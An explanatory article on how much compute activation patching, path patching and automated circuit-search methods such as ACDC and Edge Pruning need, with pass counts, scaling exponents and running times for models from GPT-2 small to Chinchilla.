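# The compute cost of activation patching, attribution patching and circuit tracing in language models

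## What a causal intervention measures and how its cost is counted

Activation patching identifies which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. A researcher runs a language model on a prompt, replaces the value computed by one part with the value that part computes on a different prompt, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into mechanisms people can understand. Each replacement requires another run of the model, and a large model has many parts, so the compute required largely determines how much of a model researchers can examine this way. Some alternatives use less compute, such as attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together from gradients, but it is hard to judge how much they save without knowing what one exact measurement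 involves.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, the list has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream.

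Each layer adds to the stream twice. Attention heads go first: they copy information from one token position to another, and the heads of a layer work in parallel, each adding its own vector. Then comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes every position separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at token position i and layer l as

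h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a the attention contribution and m the MLP contribution. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Because contributions add, a researcher can replace one with another. The researcher chooses whether a component is a whole layer, a head, a single neuron, or a learned feature from a feature dictionary (an auxiliary network that rewrites activations in more readable units), and whether it covers the whole prompt or one token position. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A 14-token prompt gives 2,016 head-position pairs and about 516,000 neuron-position pairs.

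### One patch from start to finish

The usual teaching example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary", and a simple rule for finding it is to output the name that appears only once. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the answer is a single token and the template varies in controlled ways.

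Patching needs a matched pair of prompts. The sentence above is the clean prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) creates the corrupted prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". This is still an ordinary sentence of the same length, but the answer is now "John".

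The experiment also needs a metric, a single number computed from the output. Here it is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 clean sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this metric most. Components that raise all names equally don't affect it, and it is close to linear in what each component adds. Probability is not linear in this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Computing a metric takes almost no compute compared with running the model, so they advise recording several from each run.

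A patch then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say head 9 in layer 9, with its saved clean value. Let every later layer compute from the altered stream, and read the metric.

The effect is usually put on a scale where 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour:

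effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 and the patched run −0.7. The patch has recovered 2.8 of the gap of 7 between the clean and corrupted runs, an effect of 0.4. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, applies the same formula to every layer and token position. The clean and corrupted runs can be reused for all components, and only the patched run has to be repeated, so the total compute depends mainly on the number of patched runs.

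Copying clean values into the corrupted run is called denoising. Noising goes the other way, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define a component's effect in that direction:

I(n) = L( M(clean | do(n ← n(corrupted))) ) − L( M(clean) )

M is the model, L is the metric, n is the component, and "do" marks a value that the experimenter sets rather than one the model computes. The component's contribution is the absolute value of the average of I(n) over many prompt pairs.

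Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising shows which are necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C needs both inputs, denoising only A does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but noising either one breaks it. If either input is enough for C, noising only A does not break the behaviour, because B is still intact, but denoising either one restores it.

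Real models contain backup components. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads took over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups restore about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so knocking out the original head still has a measurable effect, but one that greatly understates the head's importance. Patching in both directions, from the clean run into the corrupted run and the reverse, provides both kinds of evidence but requires roughly twice as many patched runs.

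### What the result supports

An older way to study a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as grammatical gender, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) makes this objection and draws a comparison with medicine. Medical researchers can't observe how a patient who took drug A would have responded to drug B, so they compare averages across groups. With a model, researchers can run the same input twice and change only one activation, so any change in the output must come from that activation.

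Their paper also brought the method into language model research. Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, if a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, some of the drug's effect on their health may come through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step. GPT-2 continues "The nurse said that" with "she" far more often than with "he". They gave a neuron the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse", kept the sentence unchanged, and measured how much the preference for "she" shifted. Two years later, Meng and colleagues used a variant called causal tracing to look for stored facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They added random noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then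 restored one internal state at a time, at each layer and token. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of them.

A patch still supports a narrower claim than "this part does the task". It traces only the difference between the two prompts, so if both contain names, it misses a head that detects any name. The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the fact-tracing experiment with swapped subjects instead of random noise, and the sharp peak in the MLP layers mostly disappeared; noise gave peaks two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching reward models, carries a similar warning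 about zero ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros.

Even exact patching can miss parts of a mechanism when it patches one component at a time. On the indirect-object task, Zhang and Nanda patched every head of GPT-2 small over 500 prompts and detected only one of the three main name-copying heads. A method that uses less compute may therefore match the results of exact patching and still miss part of the mechanism.

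Researchers hope to find a circuit, a small part of the model's graph that carries out a behaviour. The graph's nodes are components, and an edge joins two nodes when the output of one is a direct input to the other. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which makes up 1.1% of the pairs of head and token position. To test its faithfulness (whether it performs the task as well as the full model), they replaced the activations of the heads outside it with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They left the MLPs intact, and the circuit failed the hardest of their tests. Searching for edges instead of nodes makes the problem much larger. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts over 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters,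 and notes that an exact search for the smallest sufficient subset is intractable.

### Counting operations, passes and memory

A forward pass is one run of a model on an input. Almost all of its work is matrix multiplication, which uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives the standard estimate of about 2N floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, where N is the number of parameters, or 2 × N × T for a prompt of T tokens. The paper adds a term for attention, which grows with the length of the text. This term is small for short prompts and would equal the main term only at a length of about 12 times the width of the residual stream, or 9,216 tokens at GPT-2 small's width.

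For GPT-2 small their formula gives N of about 85 million, so a pass over the 14-token sentence takes about 2.4 billion operations. That N leaves out the embeddings, the tables that hold the token and position vectors. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that the Chinchilla paper, another study of training compute, counted them. With embeddings, GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, which raises the estimate by 46%. In very large models the embeddings are a tiny share of the parameters, so including them hardly changes the estimate.

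Methods that use gradients also need a backward pass, which works from the metric back through the layers and computes how sensitive the metric is to each activation. A backward pass is usually counted as two forward passes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing for AI, puts the ratio of backward to forward compute between 1:1 and 3:1, and close to 2:1 in typical training. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite imagery, gives the operations per token for a layer with n parameters: 2n for the forward step, 2n for the gradient for the layer's input, and 2n for the gradient for its weights. Interpretability work does not train anything, so it can skip the weight gradients if the software allows. Its backward pass then takes closer to the compute of one forward pass, so the figure of two is probably best read as a cautious convention.

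Memory is a separate limit. A plain forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs them again. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. At two bytes per value, storing those activations alone would take 5.4 gigabytes per prompt, on top of 140 gigabytes for the weights. Programmers can store less and recompute the rest. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) gives the example of keeping only every other layer's inputs, which halves the memory needed for layer inputs and adds one matrix multiplication for every other layer. According to *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021), recomputation throughout raises the backward pass to three times the compute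 of the forward pass.

Interpretability papers mostly report passes instead of operations or hours. For instance, Kramár and colleagues plot the number of forward passes each method needs to find the most important components. This count doesn't depend on the machine, and it allows a fair comparison of two methods on the same model and prompts. Comparing compute across models requires multiplying the count by the size of the model and the length of the prompt. The count also slightly overstates the compute needed for patching, because the layers before the patch are unchanged and an efficient implementation can skip them.

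Running time depends on the hardware as well as the operation count. Graphics processors are efficient only when given a lot of work at once, so researchers batch many patched runs together, and memory limits how many fit. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the space they take and speeds up arithmetic on current chips. Epoch AI measured most networks using between 0.3 and 0.75 of a processor's theoretical speed, so two jobs with the same operation count can differ by a factor of 2.5 in running time. Hardware differs in more than raw speed, and Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, also rates chips on memory and on communication between chips.

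Setting hours aside, four quantities drive the cost of exact patching: the size of the model (N), the number of components (K), the length of the prompt (T) and the number of prompt pairs (P). For a sweep in one direction,

operations ≈ 2 × N × T × K × P

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) provides a realistic example on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, with 64 prompt pairs and 576 components (144 heads at each of four token positions). Patching every component exactly for every pair would take 36,864 patched runs, or about 90 trillion operations with 14-token prompts. A modern data-centre processor could in principle do that in about a second, but GPT-2 small is a very small model, and the four quantities multiply. They are also not independent. If a researcher measures components separately at every token position, K grows with T, so doubling the prompt length roughly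 quadruples the cost.

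## How many forward passes exhaustive activation patching needs

An exhaustive sweep patches every component once for every prompt pair, and each patch takes one forward pass. If a model has S components at each token position, the prompt has T tokens and the study uses P prompt pairs, then

passes = P × (S × T + 2)

The 2 stands for the clean and corrupted runs, which all the patches for a pair share. It adds little to the total except in very coarse sweeps. Patching each head of GPT-2 small at each position of a 14-token sentence takes 2,016 patched runs and 2 reference runs. Patching a component at all positions together removes the factor T, and patching in both directions doubles S × T but not the 2.

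### Components in three models

S depends on the model and on what the researcher counts as a component. The table below compares GPT-2 small, Llama 3 8B and Chinchilla. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the 8B model 32 layers, each with 32 heads and 14,336 MLP neurons. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives Chinchilla 80 layers, each with 64 heads, and a width of 8,192. Each layer has four MLP neurons per unit of width, or 32,768.

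Every component has an edge to every later one, because each component reads the residual stream, which contains the output of everything before it. A head reads the stream three times, to form a query (what it looks for), a key (what each position offers for matching) and a value (what it copies), so each edge into a head counts three times. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, which makes 28,512 edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds 3,744 edges between heads and either the MLPs or the embedding, 78 among the MLPs and the embedding, and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491. The same rule gives the edge counts for the two larger models.

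| Patched runs per prompt pair, all positions together | GPT-2 small | Llama 3 8B | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| Attention heads | 144 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| MLP neurons | 36,864 | 458,752 | 2,621,440 |
| Edges | 32,491 | 1,592,881 | 39,667,961 |

GPT-2 small has slightly fewer edges than neurons, while Chinchilla has 15 times as many edges as neurons. Methods that look practical on GPT-2 small can therefore become impractical on a larger model sooner than you would expect from the growth in parameters.

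The edge counts also depend on conventions. In Llama 3 8B, the 32 heads of a layer share 8 sets of keys and values, and counting each shared set once roughly halves the total, to about 806,000. Sun reports 79,000 edges for Gemma-2-2B in a graph that splits each head into query, key, value and output nodes. *Optimal ablation* argues against including the edges inside a head in such graphs, because removing one amounts to ablating the whole head.

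Treating each token position separately multiplies the counts in the first three rows by T. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports an average of about 593,000 position-specific edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B on one version of the indirect-object prompts. These are 18 and 16 times the edge counts in the table. An exact sweep of the Llama 3 8B graph would take 25.7 million forward passes for a single short sentence.

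The number of edges grows much further if their endpoints are individual neurons instead of whole MLPs. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) counts 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B. Wang scores all of them without running the model, by measuring how well the directions one component writes to line up with the directions another reads from. This takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B on one consumer graphics card. But the scores show which connections the weights permit, and patching is still necessary to find out which of them the model uses on a given prompt.

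Patching components two at a time also makes the number of forward passes quadratic in the number of components. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) does this with only 120 nodes in GPT-2, a very small model. Those nodes form 7,140 pairs, so 100 prompts take 714,000 patched runs, which the paper describes as feasible with careful caching of activations.

### The Chinchilla example

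Kramár and colleagues chose Chinchilla's neurons to show how large an exhaustive sweep can become, and it is worth working out how much compute their example implies. The prompt has 1,024 tokens, and each neuron at each position is a separate component:

1. Neurons per layer: 4 × 8,192 = 32,768.
2. Neurons in the model: 80 × 32,768 = 2,621,440.
3. Neuron-position pairs: 2,621,440 × 1,024 ≈ 2.68 × 10^9, the 2.7 billion that Kramár and colleagues report.
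4. Operations per forward pass: 2 × 70 × 10^9 × 1,024 ≈ 1.43 × 10^14.
5. Operations for the sweep: 2.68 × 10^9 × 1.43 × 10^14 ≈ 3.8 × 10^23.

Training takes a forward and a backward pass over every token, or about 6 operations per parameter per token. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 70 × 10^9 × 1.4 × 10^12 ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 operations. The sweep would take 65% of that for one prompt pair in one direction. Sweeping two pairs would take more compute than training the model. A processor that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 12 years to sweep one pair.

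The approximations behind these figures introduce fairly small errors. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the rule of 6 with a detailed count of training operations for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found differences of at most 10%. Including the attention term that step 4 leaves out would add only about 2%, according to the formula in *The Case for Co-Designing Model Architectures with Hardware* (2024).

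The comparison with training is memorable, but it says as much about the training run as about patching. Dividing the operations for the sweep by those for training cancels the parameter count and leaves

sweep / training = S × T² / (3 × D)

where D is the number of training tokens. Developers now train on far more text. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites a reported 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 70B, which has 2.29 million neurons. The same sweep on that model would take about 5% of its training compute, although the number of operations, 3.4 × 10^23, is nearly as large as for Chinchilla.

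Patching larger components reduces the number of passes far more. Patching every Chinchilla head at every position of the same prompt takes 5.2 million passes, 512 times fewer than patching every neuron. Patching each head at all positions together takes only 5,120 passes, which the hypothetical processor finishes in about 12 minutes. Patching whole layers this way takes about 11 seconds. Kramár and colleagues therefore see no performance problem with the common practice of patching large components on short prompts.

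### How the cost grows with model size

A larger model is more expensive to patch for two reasons: each pass costs more, and there are more components to patch. How quickly the components multiply depends on the model's shape. Apart from the embeddings and some small terms, the *Co-Designing* paper gives the number of parameters as

N ≈ 12 × h² × L

where h is the width and L the number of layers. Suppose that developers widen a model in proportion to its depth. Then N grows as L³, so both depth and width grow as N^(1/3). The number of neurons is 4 × h × L, which grows as N^(2/3). If each head keeps a fixed size, the number of heads per layer grows with the width, so the total also grows as N^(2/3). Edges join pairs of heads, and their number grows as the square of that, N^(4/3). Every pass costs an amount proportional to N, which adds 1 to each exponent.

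| Component | Count grows as | Total operations grow as | Cost of a sweep with ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | N^(1/3) | N^(4/3) | 22 times |
| Heads or neurons | N^(2/3) | N^(5/3) | 46 times |
| Edges | N^(4/3) | N^(7/3) | 215 times |

These exponents apply when the prompt length and the number of prompt pairs are fixed, the attention term is ignored, and every parameter is used for every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so a forward pass takes less compute than the total parameter count implies.

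The Llama 3 family fits the assumption about shape quite well. The ratio of width to number of layers is 128 in the 8B model, 102 in the 70B and 130 in the 405B. From the 8B to the 405B model, parameters grow 51-fold, heads 15.8-fold and neurons 14.6-fold. This gives exponents of 0.70 for heads and 0.68 for neurons, both close to the predicted 2/3. The edge count rises from 1.6 million to 391 million, an exponent of 1.40, which is close to the predicted 4/3.

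Other pairs of models don't follow this pattern. Gopher, DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, has the same 80 layers as Chinchilla but is twice as wide. It has four times the parameters but only twice the heads and neurons, so the exponent between the two models is 1/2 for components and about 1 for edges. If a model grew only in depth, components would grow as N and edges as N². Head size also affects the count. Among the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, one with 306 million parameters has 320 heads of size 64, while one with 425 million has only 180 because its heads are twice as large. The exponents 5/3 and 7/3 are therefore more useful for estimating growth over a wide range of sizes than for comparing two particular models.

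### Savings that keep the result exact

Running the whole model for every patch repeats a lot of computation. Several shortcuts avoid this and give the same effect, apart from rounding.

The program can skip the layers before the patch by storing the residual stream from the reference run and restarting at the patched layer. If components are spread evenly over L layers, the average patch then recomputes (L + 1) / 2 layers, or about half the model. Storing the residual stream at every layer of Chinchilla for 1,024 tokens takes about 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per value, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. Patching an edge saves more computation, because it changes only the receiving component's input and the program can restart at that component. The later of two randomly chosen layers is on average two thirds of the way through the model, so about a third of the model remains to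 run.

A patch at one position also leaves all earlier positions unchanged, because a token in these models can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. The program can therefore keep the earlier positions' keys and values and recompute only from the patched position onwards, which on average is half the prompt. Restarting by both layer and position cuts a sweep to about a quarter of its original compute. For the Chinchilla example, that is roughly 10^23 operations, still 16% of the training compute. The saving by position disappears when a researcher patches a component at all positions at once.

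Patches at positions before the first token where the two prompts differ need no run, because the activations there are identical and swapping them has no effect. In the indirect-object example from the previous section, the clean and corrupted sentences first differ at the tenth of 14 tokens. That leaves five positions, which reduces the 2,016 head patches to 720. Each of those 720 runs recomputes, on average, 3 positions and about half the layers, so the sweep takes about as much compute as 84 full passes, a 24-fold reduction. The reduction is much smaller for a factual prompt that opens with the subject, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", because the clean and corrupted prompts differ almost from the beginning.

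Batching reduces the running time of activation patching but not the number of operations. A processor has to read the model's weights from memory for every pass, and with a 14-token prompt it does little arithmetic for each weight it reads. Running many patched copies of the prompt together lets it read the weights once for the whole batch. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ran 1,600 exact head patches on a Qwen3 model in 14 seconds with batches of 16, or 9 milliseconds per patch. Once a batch is large enough to keep the processor busy, running time rises in proportion to the number of patches.

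In their timings, patching all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, still took between 53 and 125 seconds per prompt with batching, depending on the task, on a single data-centre graphics processor. Repeating that for 100 prompts would take between 1.5 and 3.5 hours for that one layer.

These shortcuts don't change the scaling exponents. Restarting saves about half of the work for components and about two thirds for edges, whether the model has 32 layers or 126, and the saving by position depends on the prompt, not the model. A model with ten times the parameters still takes about 46 times as much compute to sweep neuron by neuron.

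Patching coarser components lowers the exponent only if the components grow with the model. Grouping neurons into blocks of 64 divides the number of patches by 64 at every model size, so the exponent stays at 5/3. Patching whole layers lowers it to 4/3, but it measures only the combined effect of everything in a layer, so it can't recover the effects of individual neurons. Subset sampling and block patching reduce the number of passes by patching many components together, but they need extra assumptions or further measurements to work back towards individual components.

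When patching still takes too much compute, researchers often use fewer prompts. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns from examples in its prompt, used small test sets because the full set of patching experiments took so much compute. Kramár and colleagues ran many of their comparisons on a single prompt pair, partly because exact effects are easier to collect that way. They warn that their results may not carry over to other prompts. Compute falls in proportion to the number of prompts, but an effect measured on one sentence may reflect a particular name or object in it instead of the behaviour under study.

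## Automated circuit search: algorithms, pass counts and running times

An exhaustive sweep measures each component or edge separately and leaves the rest of the model intact. A set of components and edges is a circuit if the model still performs the task when everything outside the set is corrupted. Separate measurements can't establish this, because one component can compensate when another is corrupted. Researchers have therefore written algorithms that remove many edges and repeatedly test those that remain.

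### Path patching: testing one edge

Ordinary activation patching changes a component's output for everything downstream, so it doesn't show which later components respond to the change. Path patching limits the change to one connection. Wang and colleagues used it to work out their 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task. To test whether head h directly affects a later head r, they proceed as follows:

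1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with h set to its corrupted value and every other head frozen at its clean value. Save the value that r would have taken.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with r set to that saved value, let the later layers respond, and read the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks any route from h to r that passes through them. The MLPs are not frozen, so "directly" here means without passing through another head.

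Each edge takes two passes on top of the two reference runs. A single run of step 2 gives the new value of every possible receiver of h, so all edges from h can share that run. Testing all the edges between heads in GPT-2 small would therefore take 144 + 28,512 = 28,656 passes per prompt pair.

The same method works for longer paths. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) extends it to any number of paths through an arbitrary computational graph. The number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth, and testing each one takes part of a forward pass, so automated searches mostly test edges instead.

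### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts with the whole graph and visits the components in order from the output back to the input. At each component it tries removing every incoming edge in turn. "Removing" an edge means that the receiving component gets the sender's corrupted value instead of its current one:

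input to v = (sum of current outputs over kept edges) + (sum of corrupted outputs over removed edges)

The corrupted outputs come from a single saved run, so each test needs only one new forward pass per prompt.

ACDC decides whether to keep a removal by comparing output distributions. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If G is the full model, H the current subgraph and H′ the subgraph without the edge, ACDC makes the removal permanent when

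KL(G, H′) − KL(G, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total, so many small losses can add up.

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 small, 432 more than the 32,491 in the previous section. The difference is three for each of the 144 heads, which matches the edges from a head's query, key and value to its own output. Testing every edge on 50 prompt pairs would take about 1.6 million forward passes. This is an upper limit because the search can skip edges into any component that has lost all its outgoing edges and so can't affect the output.

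This shortcut probably explains much of the variation in running time. Conmy and colleagues report a run of 8 minutes on one A100 GPU, using 50 prompts and a graph of about 11,600 edges in which heads were not split into query, key and value. Larger runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. Researchers seldom know the right threshold in advance, and the usual evaluation repeats the search at 21 thresholds.

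In an exhaustive sweep the patches are independent, so 100 processors can finish about 100 times sooner than one. ACDC has to test edges one at a time, because each result depends on which edges the search has already removed. It can batch the prompts within a test, but it must still run up to 32,923 tests in sequence.

Running the tests independently would change the result when either of two inputs is enough for a component. Separate tests would discard both inputs, whereas ACDC removes the first and then keeps the second because the component now needs it. Conmy and colleagues built a toy model with this property, and ACDC recovered only one of the two inputs. The resulting circuit preserves the behaviour but omits part of the mechanism, and which input remains depends on the search order. On one of their tasks, they had to change the order in which ACDC visited the heads to get better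 results.

On real tasks, ACDC recovered much of what researchers had found by hand. For a task in which GPT-2 small completes a date range with a later year, it selected 68 edges, all in the manually derived circuit. On the indirect-object task, it returned nine heads, all from the known circuit of 26. It found the heads that make the right answer less likely only at a much lower threshold, which also added many heads that the earlier study had not documented.

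### Why the searches are heuristic

ACDC is a greedy algorithm that never reconsiders a removal, and it doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. Guaranteeing that by brute force would require checking every subset of edges. GPT-2 small has 2^32,923 such subsets, a number with 9,911 digits.

A fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist for the general problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyses many versions of the problem for multilayer perceptrons and proves that many are intractable. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, this means no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Many versions remain intractable even when certain features of the model or circuit are small, and several kinds of approximation don't help. Some more modest questions are tractable. Transformers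 contain multilayer perceptrons, so their general case is presumably no easier.

These are worst-case results, and they don't rule out finding a good circuit in a particular trained model. Checking a circuit is also much easier than finding one. A researcher can corrupt everything outside a candidate circuit and measure the output, which takes about one forward pass per prompt regardless of how the candidate was found. This shows whether the circuit is sufficient on those prompts, but not whether a smaller one exists. Most researchers don't need proof that a circuit is minimal, and in practice want to know how good a circuit they can get for a given amount of compute.

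### Edge Pruning: learning all the edges together

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, replaced the sequence of separate tests with an optimisation problem. They freeze the model's weights and give each edge from component j to component i a mask value z between 0 and 1. The input to component i becomes

Σ over j of [ z(j, i) × current output of j + (1 − z(j, i)) × corrupted output of j ]

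The edge is intact when z = 1 and carries the corrupted value when z = 0, as in ACDC. Intermediate values blend the two, which makes the output a smooth function of the masks, so gradient descent can adjust all of them together. Training minimises the KL divergence between the masked model and the full one, plus a penalty that pushes the fraction of removed edges towards a target. It was difficult to reach very sparse circuits with edge masks alone, so each component also has a mask that can remove all its outgoing edges at once. After training, the program rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

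For GPT-2 small, Bhaskar and colleagues trained for 3,000 steps with 32 examples per step, or 96,000 examples in total, many of them repeats when the dataset is small. Each example takes a clean run for the target distribution, a corrupted run, a masked run and a backward pass. If the backward pass counts as two forward passes, each example takes the equivalent of five forward passes, and the full training takes about 480,000. ACDC could need up to 6.6 million forward passes for 200 prompts.

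Edge Pruning needs more memory than a normal forward pass because it has to store each component's output separately. The residual stream normally holds only the sum of these outputs, but in Edge Pruning every receiving component mixes them with different masks. By the last layer of GPT-2 small, the program stores 157 vectors per token, plus the corrupted versions, where the normal stream holds one.

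The paper compares three methods on a version of the indirect-object task with 30 sentence templates, using one H100 (a newer processor than the A100). The third method, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. Each circuit omits 96.6% of the edges. A lower KL divergence means a more faithful circuit.

| Method | 200 examples: time | KL | 400 examples: time | KL | 100,000 examples: time | KL |
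|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 5.2 hours | 0.92 | 11.3 hours | 0.88 | not run | – |
| EAP | 21 seconds | 3.47 | 43 seconds | 3.66 | 3.4 hours | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 46 minutes | 0.25 | 49 minutes | 0.22 | 51 minutes | 0.20 |

ACDC's circuits do worse here than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a KL divergence of 0.69, although ACDC performs much better on the single-template version of the task that Conmy and colleagues used. Extrapolating from 200 examples suggests that ACDC would need over three months for 100,000.

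Edge Pruning takes almost the same time for every dataset because the number of training steps is fixed. This is an advantage when a behaviour takes many varied prompts to specify. On small datasets, EAP is still far faster, according to the paper.

The same property helps with large models. Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to study how CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter coding model, evaluates expressions such as "(not False and True) or False", once with an instruction and once with three worked examples in the prompt. The model's graph has 3.87 million edges, 118 times as many as GPT-2 small's, but training took only twice as many steps (6,000). Each run used 32 H100s and 600 gigabytes of RAM for about 35 hours, or about 1,120 GPU-hours per circuit. The whole project used around 5,000 GPU-hours.

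The circuits kept 1,041 edges for the instruction prompt and 1,464 for the worked examples. Accuracy fell from 82% for the full model to 79.25% for the circuit with the instruction, and from 89.25% to 87.25% with the worked examples. ACDC would have had to test 118 times as many edges as in GPT-2 small, on a model about 111 times as large. Multiplying its 5.2-hour run on GPT-2 small by both factors gives nearly eight years on one H100.

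Learning the masks together can still produce different circuits on different runs. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search from 12 random starting points. The circuits were similar in size and faithfulness, but a typical pair shared only 50% to 70% of the edges that appeared in either circuit. Identifying the essential edges therefore takes several runs, which increases the compute required accordingly.

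### Attempts to reduce the cost

*PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps every test in ACDC but makes each one faster by storing most of the model's numbers in fewer bits. Reducing everything from 32 bits to 8 ruins the search, because changing one edge has a small effect that 8-bit arithmetic may round to zero or lose when adding it to a larger number. PAHQ therefore computes the head under test in 32 bits, the other heads in 8 and the rest of the model in 16.

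On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this cut the running time from 99 minutes to 21 and memory use from 6.2 gigabytes to 4.2. The program must keep fetching high-precision weights for the next head, and most of the time saved came from overlapping that transfer with computation. Without the overlap, a run still took 94 minutes.

Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a method separates the edges of a manually derived circuit from all others. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On the indirect-object task, ACDC scored 0.98, PAHQ 0.96 and the plain 8-bit version 0.53. The gap between ACDC and PAHQ was larger on a Python documentation task, where they scored 0.95 and 0.89. Conmy and colleagues had reported 0.87 for ACDC on the indirect-object task, so the set-ups must differ somewhere, and it is safer to compare scores within each paper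 than between them.

PAHQ doesn't reduce the number of passes. The compute for an edge-by-edge search grows as roughly the 7/3 power of the parameter count, so a run that is 4.8 times faster allows a model only about twice as large in the same time. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that the method doesn't solve the problem of scale.

*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) introduces HAP, which narrows the search by ranking edges with EAP and discarding those with low scores before running Edge Pruning on the rest. On GPT-2 small with 200 examples, HAP took 1,579 seconds on one H100, compared with 2,921 for Edge Pruning alone. The circuits were about equally faithful, with KL divergences of 0.188 and 0.190.

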